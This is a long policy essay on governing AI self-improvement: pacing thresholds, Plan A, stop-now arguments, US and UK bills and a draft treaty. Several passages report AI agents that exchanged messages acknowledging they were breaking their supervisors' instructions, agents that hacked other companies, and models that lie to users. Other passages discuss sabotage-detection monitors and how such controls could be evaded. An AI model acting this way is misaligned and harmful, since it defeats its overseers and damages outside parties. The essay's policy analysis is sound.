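IFP does not think the evidence justifies moving resources yet. It hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on a threshold, since those who expect slow progress don't expect anyone to reach it. Paced research might still improve AI much faster than today's research does. IFP mainly wants to prevent daily jumps as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Mythos models.

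It also proposes five criteria for any measure that governments adopt in the near term. The measure should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
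- avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies

IFP's procedure is weakest when a company crosses a threshold, because that would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources. Someone would still have to decide whether to act. IFP's list of what the guidelines should contain also has no item on when the restrictions end.

Chan and colleagues suggest stronger tools. Governments could let a company continue developing or deploying its systems only if it meets certain conditions, such as reliable monitoring of its automated research. Another condition could be a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Unlike IFP's thresholds, which mark points at which a company must change course, this limit would not cap how capable systems eventually become, but it would give everyone more time to check each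 step.

Governments could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular workloads. In an emergency, they could then interrupt a company's automated research without shutting down the services its customers use. They could also require companies to run certain tests and systems on networks cut off from the internet. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in July, so someone would need to check that the isolation works.

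These tools restrict what companies do. To influence where the resources go instead, Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, grants of compute and advance commitments to buy useful products.

### A worked example

The following example of such a rule, including its numbers, is invented. It uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

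- **Trigger:** the time horizon of a company's best internal model at least doubles within 60 days.
- **Response:** the company halves the compute that its AI agents use for research on new capabilities, compared with the previous three months. It moves the rest to safety research, resilience or serving customers.
- **Release condition:** outside testers plant 100 acts of sabotage in the agents' work, and the company's monitors catch at least 95.
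- **Adjudicator:** evaluators inside the company take the measurements, CAISI decides whether the company has met each condition, and the company can appeal to a court.

Suppose the company's best model has a time horizon of 40 hours on 1 March, and a new model reaches 90 hours on 20 April. The time horizon has more than doubled in 50 days, so the rule applies. The company's agents had been using 200,000 chips for capability research and must give up 100,000 of them. In June the monitors catch 82 of the 100 acts of sabotage, so the limit stays. In August they catch 96, and CAISI lifts the limit.

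A company could get around every part of this rule. For example, it could stay just below the trigger with a time horizon that doubled every 61 days, which would grow about 63-fold in a year. In June, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months, which gives eightfold growth in a year. Adding a limit on annual growth would close this loophole.

The company could also delay the measurement, or give the model poor tools during it, unless the evaluators chose the timing and the tools. Even honest evaluators might miss the trigger if models became too capable for the tests to measure. For example, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

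The response is even harder to enforce. A company that expected to cross the line could spend the preceding months running far more agents than it needed, so that half of the inflated total would still be enough. It could also relabel some of its work as safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, for example, but it also makes the model a better research agent. And if new methods halved the computing power each agent needed, the company could do the same amount of research on half the chips. The limit would therefore weaken fastest when automated research was going well, which is when it would matter most.

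To meet the release condition, the company could train its monitors on the kinds of sabotage the testers used last time, so the testers would need new kinds for each round. CAISI might also come under political pressure to let a favoured company off.

Evaluators with the access Amodei describes could prevent much of this, since they would see how the company used its chips day to day, but they could do nothing about a rival that had not accepted the rule.

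### Plan A

The most detailed picture of a coordinated slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by a forecasting group. The announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about such deals, gives the main dates:

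1. In 2029, the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5%. All of these chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, companies go on training better models in these data centres, below a ceiling on capabilities. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
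3. In 2035, they stop raising it, at about the level of top human experts. They use huge numbers of these AI systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable ones safe.
4. In 2040, once they are confident that they have solved this problem, development resumes.

Companies would also have to publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with one of the plan's creators. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

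Plan A answers all three of Anthropic's questions. Reaching the ceiling triggers the pause, confidence that the AI systems are safe lifts it, and the two governments decide together. Each government therefore has a veto, which protects it from being cheated but could also leave the two deadlocked.

The plan does not aim for the longest possible delay. Alexander points out that arms control treaties break down, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, which the group thinks could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university laboratory's hardware might eventually be enough to train such a system, and inspectors could not then find everyone able to do it.

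*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a serious objection. The deal would hold back software from about 2030 but let compute keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, developers would have about 10,000 times as much compute, and the intelligence explosion that the plan was meant to prevent could be much faster. The two governments could also limit the number of chips, but that would leave less compute for safety research and everything else. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly argues that growing compute limits how long such an agreement can last, so Plan A's five-year pause might be too long to hold.

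### Is pacing too vague and too convenient?

Some people who want AI development to stop think the employees were too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, called "pace" a weasel word. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".

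That is a good defence of the letter as a petition, but it does not help anyone writing a rule. A rule needs a definite trigger, and the signatories might well disagree about where to set it.

Others doubt the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that AI companies are in a dangerous race, but asks whether they should be allowed to police themselves. A slowdown could also protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

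Amodei would presumably reply that evaluators and governments should do the policing. Anthropic has called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and it has started working with some already. OpenAI has said that it won't go public this year while it continues its safety work. These steps require some sacrifice, but companies can take them and still build more capable models as fast as before. A company would give stronger evidence of good faith by accepting a binding limit on its own research and letting outsiders decide when the limit applied.

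### Is it a first step to central control?

Critics on the other side fear that any means of slowing AI would end in "international tyranny", as Mowshowitz reports them calling it. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter shares part of this worry, and promised to fight any permanent pause and any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Officials could also use such powers to favour one company.

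The objection is strongest against Plan A, under which two governments would control nearly all of the world's AI chips and allow AI-driven economic growth only in closely monitored zones. Alexander concedes that it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" to stop chips and algorithms from ever improving to the point where small computers could train dangerous AI, although the plan aims to finish before then. The plan also does badly on IFP's criteria, because it would be enormously expensive if the feared acceleration never came. One commenter on the announcement doubted that private companies would survive the process, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would probably take them over.

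This objection applies much less to IFP's version. Its guidelines would not be binding at first, and its last criterion rules out regulators that are likely to be misused. Still, guidelines can become law, and an agency that can move a company's compute has real power over that company.

Supporters reply that governments will intervene in a crisis whether or not they have prepared, and that emergency powers are usually broader and vaguer than rules written beforehand. This argument is persuasive if the rules have narrow triggers, expiry dates and a right of appeal. An official who wanted to hold back one company would then have to show that it had met a trigger that applied to every company.

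## The case for stopping now

Under a pacing agreement, companies would go on building more capable AI until one of them crossed an agreed threshold. People who want to stop now would instead halt development of the most capable systems first and let it resume only once someone had shown that it was safe, if at all. Supporters of a halt include Senator Bernie Sanders, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and some employees of the companies that would have to stop.

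Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers admit that they cannot reliably control the AI systems they build.
2. Losing control of a sufficiently capable system could be irreversible.
3. The warning before such a loss may be too short to act on.
4. When a mistake could be irreversible, the people taking the risk should have to show that it is acceptable.

### How well the premises hold up

The best evidence that control is unreliable comes from the companies' own disclosures. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. The agents had sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors'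 instructions. Sanders's office says Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their AI systems hacked into other companies.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why AI is hard to control. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can edit the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside it to give it a particular goal. Users can still easily get models to produce output that developers tried to prevent, and some models lie to their users. Scher and colleagues infer that if companies can't fix these problems, they are unlikely to solve the much harder ones that come with superintelligence.

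The premise is therefore true of today's models. The case that it will hold for future models is weaker, because companies could release models with these flaws without ruining themselves, and they may try harder when a flaw could ruin them. Sanders's office doubts that they will. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all once pledged to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and the office finds that none has taken meaningful steps to honour that pledge. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the July incident, but only for two weeks.

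Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, terrorism and mass unemployment, but might not recover from losing power to AI systems able to stop people from taking it back. They report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. A former British defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, compares the scale of the threat to that of nuclear war.

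These estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check, and most of the researchers surveyed gave lower ones. But the premise holds as long as the chance is too large to ignore. Whether the chance is 2% or 20% affects how much the world should give up to avoid the outcome.

The claim about short warning depends on how quickly automated research would speed up progress, which is disputed. Scher and colleagues think that substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years of AI taking over AI research. The July incident supports both sides. It gave warning while the damage was still limited, so dangerous behaviour need not appear all at once. The British MP Alex Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, expects it to be the first of many such incidents unless governments act. Warnings may well come, but OpenAI took time to notice this one, and even the disclosure bills have moved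 slowly through Congress, so governments may be too slow to act on future warnings.

The burden of proof is the most contested premise. Scher and colleagues point out that societies take strict precautions against far less likely disasters, for instance in the nuclear industry. But most governments with a nuclear industry license reactors instead of banning them, so the comparison supports a licensing system at least as well as a stop. Scher and colleagues would answer that engineers know what makes a reactor safe, whereas nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. People who accept every other premise tend to choose between licensing and a stop based on whether they think an agency could learn to tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

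The burden of proof for resuming development can also be set so high that no evidence would satisfy the judges, which would make a temporary stop permanent.

Even if all four premises are true, they support a worldwide stop much better than a national one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the stop elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

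### Two open letters

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

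No pause followed. One of the signatories, Elon Musk, now leads the AI company xAI. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen even without him. Others in the industry may reason the same way, which would help explain why a voluntary appeal achieved so little.

A second statement, in October 2025, dropped the six-month term and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the former White House adviser Steve Bannon among the first signatories, and tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year.

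The two texts ask for different things. The 2023 letter would have stopped work that companies were already doing, and would have let them resume after six months regardless of what anyone had learned. The 2025 statement sets a condition for lifting its ban, but the ban covers superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. That probably made the statement easier to sign. The statement doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a company may come before it has to stop, and legislators have had to answer that question in every bill since.

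### The bills

Sanders introduced the first of them, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March 2026. It quotes both open letters, but it would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States instead of stopping research. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks, even if nobody uses it for AI. The ban could therefore apply to a large scientific supercomputer.

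The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to do three things and expressly ended it:

- have the government approve AI products before release
- prevent job losses from AI and share its profits with the public
- make sure that new data centres create union jobs, have local consent, receive no subsidies, and neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment

These conditions are poorly suited to the danger of self-improving AI. Congress might solve the safety problem and still be unable to lift the moratorium because it could not agree about union jobs. Or it might meet every condition without restricting self-improvement, since the required approval applies to products before release, not to models a company uses internally. Existing data centres could also keep running, so companies could continue training better models as their methods improved.

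The bill would make it hard for companies to build abroad instead. It would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, and hardly any country has them. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day Sanders introduced it.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a system, and get its approval before releasing one to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

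The sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) describes the bill as unveiled, and includes only systems that exceed human ability and those that could destroy or disempower humanity. Only the first wording would ban an AI that did most office work as well as a competent employee.

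But the bill's reach depends mainly on its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's ability to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, inside a company or outside it.

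The bill would therefore cover internal models, which most disclosure laws handle badly. Its penalties are also far heavier than those in any disclosure bill. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

Some of the people the bill would regulate support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But according to Fortune, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The day before the bill's release, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

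Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is narrower. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026), citing a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, reports that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that independently change their objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

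Khanna had not yet introduced the bill when the summary appeared at the end of September. In November, Casar was also presenting a ban on self-improvement as work for the next Congress. The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority and could win some Republican support. He referred the interviewer to the broader bill he had introduced with Sanders for how it would work. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and never defines it.

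In Britain, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and in September Sobel presented the Commons with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it could neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill would also restrict "precursor" resources, which the draft limits to those measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput.

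The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. The government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### A draft international agreement

A national ban cannot bind other countries, so Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written a full draft of an international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit other countries with security guarantees and access to permitted AI, or with sanctions if necessary. The agreement would limit both training compute and research that makes training more efficient. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

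The limits on training depend on the total compute used:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition has to approve the training run and monitor it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is one hundredth of the level at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply. It is also below the compute used to train some models already released to the public. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

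Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set the limits low because setting them too high could be disastrous. They also expect models trained at 10^24 FLOP to become more capable each year as methods improve, so negotiators might need to lower the limits.

To enforce its limits on training, the coalition would supervise the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small group with hidden chips could therefore break the monitoring rule easily, but it would need years to break the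 outright prohibition unless it linked several clusters.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and inspections. Factories that make new chips would have to account for them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later take over some of this work. It is hard to know whether these measures would find enough of the chips and whether rival governments would trust the results.

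Limits on chips would not be enough, because algorithms would keep getting more efficient. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes compliance harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want this prohibition to be as narrow as possible and compare it to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

The research ban matters more now than it did when the agreement was drafted in 2025. The agreement was meant to stop AI before it could automate AI research, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. The agreement would let companies keep running models like that. An inspector who can tell only that a chip is running an existing model cannot tell whether the model is drafting contracts or inventing a better training method. To prevent self-improvement, the coalition would need to see what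 the models were working on, which is considerably more intrusive.

The agreement would end when AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If each had a veto, as in Plan A, either could keep the restrictions in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

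Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up benefits from more advanced AI, and the United States would give up its lead. The plan would also harm industry and financial markets, and its inspections might leak secrets. The powers it requires could help authoritarian governments, though they think the current race helps them more. In 2025 they believed the plan was technically sufficient, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They conceded that the political will for it did not exist, but drafted it so that governments would have a plan ready if that changed. They propose introducing it in stages.

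### What each definition would catch

Lawmakers can define a banned activity by an AI system's capabilities, its uses, or the resources that go into it, but each definition fails in a different way.

The precursor clause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers models based on what they can do. Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that companies already use, and this is largely fair. The bill's sponsors announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and the bill lists both abilities. Even if a court read "automate" to mean automating all AI research, which no current model does, the clause also covers models that "greatly accelerate" research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Few executives would risk 20 years in prison on a narrow reading of "greatly".

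A definition based on ability also applies regardless of what people use a model for. The programming skill that helps a bank fix its website also helps a laboratory fix its training code, so the bank's coding assistant could be as illegal as the laboratory's. A university that downloaded such a model would "possess" a banned system. The sponsors want their new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That may be feasible for knowledge of weapons, but it is hard to see how a company could remove a model's ability to help with AI research without making it poor at programming.

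The criminal penalties make this harsher because, Reason reports, they cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so anyone who trained a large model would know that it might have one of the six characteristics. A prosecutor could therefore argue that even a cautious developer had been reckless.

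Khanna's bill and Casar's proposal look at what happens inside the laboratory instead. This spares the bank, but it requires a line between forbidden and ordinary work. Consider three cases:

1. An engineer asks a coding assistant to fix an error in some training code.
2. A team of AI agents runs experiments for a week, and a person approves the results.
3. An AI system designs and trains its successor, and nobody reviews it.

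A ban on recursive self-improvement clearly covers the third case, but leading companies now mostly work somewhere between the first two. If the law forbids only complete autonomy, a company can comply by paying someone to approve every step without reading it. If it forbids any AI assistance in improving models, it bans ordinary programming tools. A workable rule would probably have to name specific acts. For example, it could forbid AI agents to start a training run above a certain size unless a named person had reviewed the design and could explain it. Inspectors would need access to the company's records to enforce even that rule, so the auditors in Khanna's bill are essential.

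Limits on resources are the easiest to write clearly, because people can count chips and FLOP, but they are also the least directly tied to the danger. A cap on compute stops a large, harmless model and allows a small, dangerous one. The British definition describes exactly what people fear, but it is hard to apply, because a developer might not know that a system could defeat the police and the army until it had done so.

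The table applies these definitions to three examples. Several of the answers are matters of judgement.

| | A leading model on sale today | A coding assistant inside an AI laboratory | AI that trains its successor without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: superintelligence | Unclear if "match" is enough, probably legal otherwise | The same | Banned if it or its successor meets the definition |
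| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: precursors | Banned, by the sponsors' own description | Banned | Banned |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Legal with a licence | Probably legal while people direct the work | Banned until the agency approves it |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Legal | Legal | Legal in existing data centres |
| British bill | Probably legal | Probably legal | Banned only if it could overcome the state, or needs restricted resources |
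| MIRI's draft agreement | Legal to run, illegal to train again at that scale | Legal to run, but not for research that advances frontier AI | Banned |

Only Khanna's row covers the third example and clearly excludes the other two. Khanna's approach is therefore the most promising for anyone mainly worried about self-improvement, although the public summary does not define the hardest terms. Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous would want the precursor clause to be broad, but the sponsors have not argued this. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

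### Allies who want less

Several people who fear superintelligence still oppose a ban like this one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the danger seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was needed. Three weeks earlier, he had called on Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to agree on an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race.

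Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer who often criticizes AI companies, has wanted a federal AI agency since 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

Marcus's position on whether a ban should be permanent is in some ways closer to MIRI's than the bill's is. MIRI's agreement and the 2025 statement both include a condition for ending, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence even if researchers learned to build it safely. Sanders and Casar could fix this by adding a condition for lifting the ban, although a future Congress could also repeal the law.

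The objection to acting alone is harder to answer. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it leaves open what would happen if Chinese companies kept developing AI. The bill would have the new department and the State Department seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, supported by export controls. The domestic pause would not wait for those agreements. If MIRI's estimate is right, negotiators would have about six months before the United States lost its lead.

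## The case for pressing ahead without new restrictions

The Trump administration does not intend to risk that lead. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it through new global institutions, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

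Opponents of new restrictions make three main arguments, which rest on different premises. The strategic argument is that AI will be so powerful that the United States has to stay ahead of China. The sceptical argument is that AI companies exaggerate how powerful it is and may profit from doing so. The institutional argument is that, although AI could be dangerous, rules written too early would make matters worse.

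Trump uses the first two arguments together, although they are in tension. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that he had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a "hoax", and in the UN speech he drew parallels with climate change, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026).

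### Current US policy

The Trump administration has mostly removed AI rules or tried to prevent them. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it scrapped President Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump returned to office. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing burdensome regulations, and an executive order that December sought to protect developers from differing state laws.

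The Trump administration came closest to supervising frontier models with an executive order in June 2026. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, Newsday reports. The order he signed on 2 June lets developers give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but forbids interpreting this as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). It is unclear how much the delay changed, since *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

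In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but they had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests covered automated research.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that under the accord each company will adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the results. The text says it may make sense to write these steps into law later. For now Trump calls them "morally binding", which means no court can enforce them. Duball, in *White House, major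 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick with self-regulation.

Six days before the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI alone. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took this as an admission that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. The accord still leaves most of that work to the companies. Trump promised to appoint an overseer and a committee of about ten people, but only after consulting the industry.

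The US administration opposes any international framework for AI, but it still talks to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It would rather shape global norms by having the best technology.

### The argument from national advantage

The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. On this view, a country that restrains itself lets a rival decide what AI is for and how carefully to build it, without making AI safer.

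People who are very worried about AI can still accept this argument. They might believe that AI could soon decide wars, that nobody can reliably control it, and that neither the United States nor China can check what the other is doing. They might still want American companies to build such AI first, because those companies answer to independent courts and a free press. Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, opposes a full stop partly for this reason.

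The administration also wants to win by getting other countries to use American technology. At a summit in India in February, it promoted exports and "real AI sovereignty" as an alternative to global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that Kratsios again urged countries, this time at the Security Council, to build their own ability to understand and use AI.

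China is competing for the same users. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and asked countries to promote open-source models, as China does. If American companies held back their models, some of those countries would presumably build on Chinese ones.

How strongly competition with China supports pressing ahead depends on the size of the US lead and the length of the delay. Trump told the UN that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). If so, it can give up some of its lead for safety. If the lead is only about six months, as MIRI estimates, a long pause would erase it, but a three-week delay for testing would not. The argument is therefore fairly strong against the Sanders and Casar bill and weak against disclosure laws, which barely slow developers.

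The argument for winning the race also assumes that the winner could control what it built. OpenAI could not control its own agents in July, and a more capable system that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten Americans before anyone else. Altman told the Security Council that a race is no excuse for rash decisions and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* warns that the race itself could cause a war, because as one country approaches superintelligence, the country in second place has a strong reason to cripple its rival's AI programme, by force if necessary. It also argues that sovereignty does not protect a country from a pandemic that starts abroad with an AI-designed weapon.

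Finally, China may be more willing to accept limits than the strategic argument supposes. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's. Accepting inspectors would go much further. But if China accepted them and they found it was complying, the United States would lose its main reason to hurry. People who make the strategic argument in good faith should therefore want to know whether inspections could work.

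### Do the companies exaggerate?

When Anthropic proposed the option of a coordinated slowdown in June, some researchers thought it was mostly marketing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who said that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down, and gave a slowdown "zero chance" because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. (Musk has since signed the September accord, but the four steps deal with controls and audits, not speed.)

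The timing gave skeptics some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic published its proposal days after it confidentially filed to go public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Two months earlier it had withheld a model from the public, saying the model was too good at finding software flaws. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. And if its warnings lead to expensive rules, it can afford to comply when smaller rivals can't. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each released new models within about a week of first calling for a slower pace.

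However, a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it, and some of the evidence does not depend on Anthropic's good faith. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. The employees who signed the July letter anonymously got no publicity for it, although those who own shares in their employers could still profit from hype.

Distrust of the companies is also a poor reason to leave them unregulated. If Anthropic overstates what its models can do, or another company understates the danger to avoid regulation, the public needs somebody independent to measure the models. Neither Riedl nor Giansiracusa told the magazine that AI should go unregulated, so it would be wrong to count them as supporters of Trump's policy.

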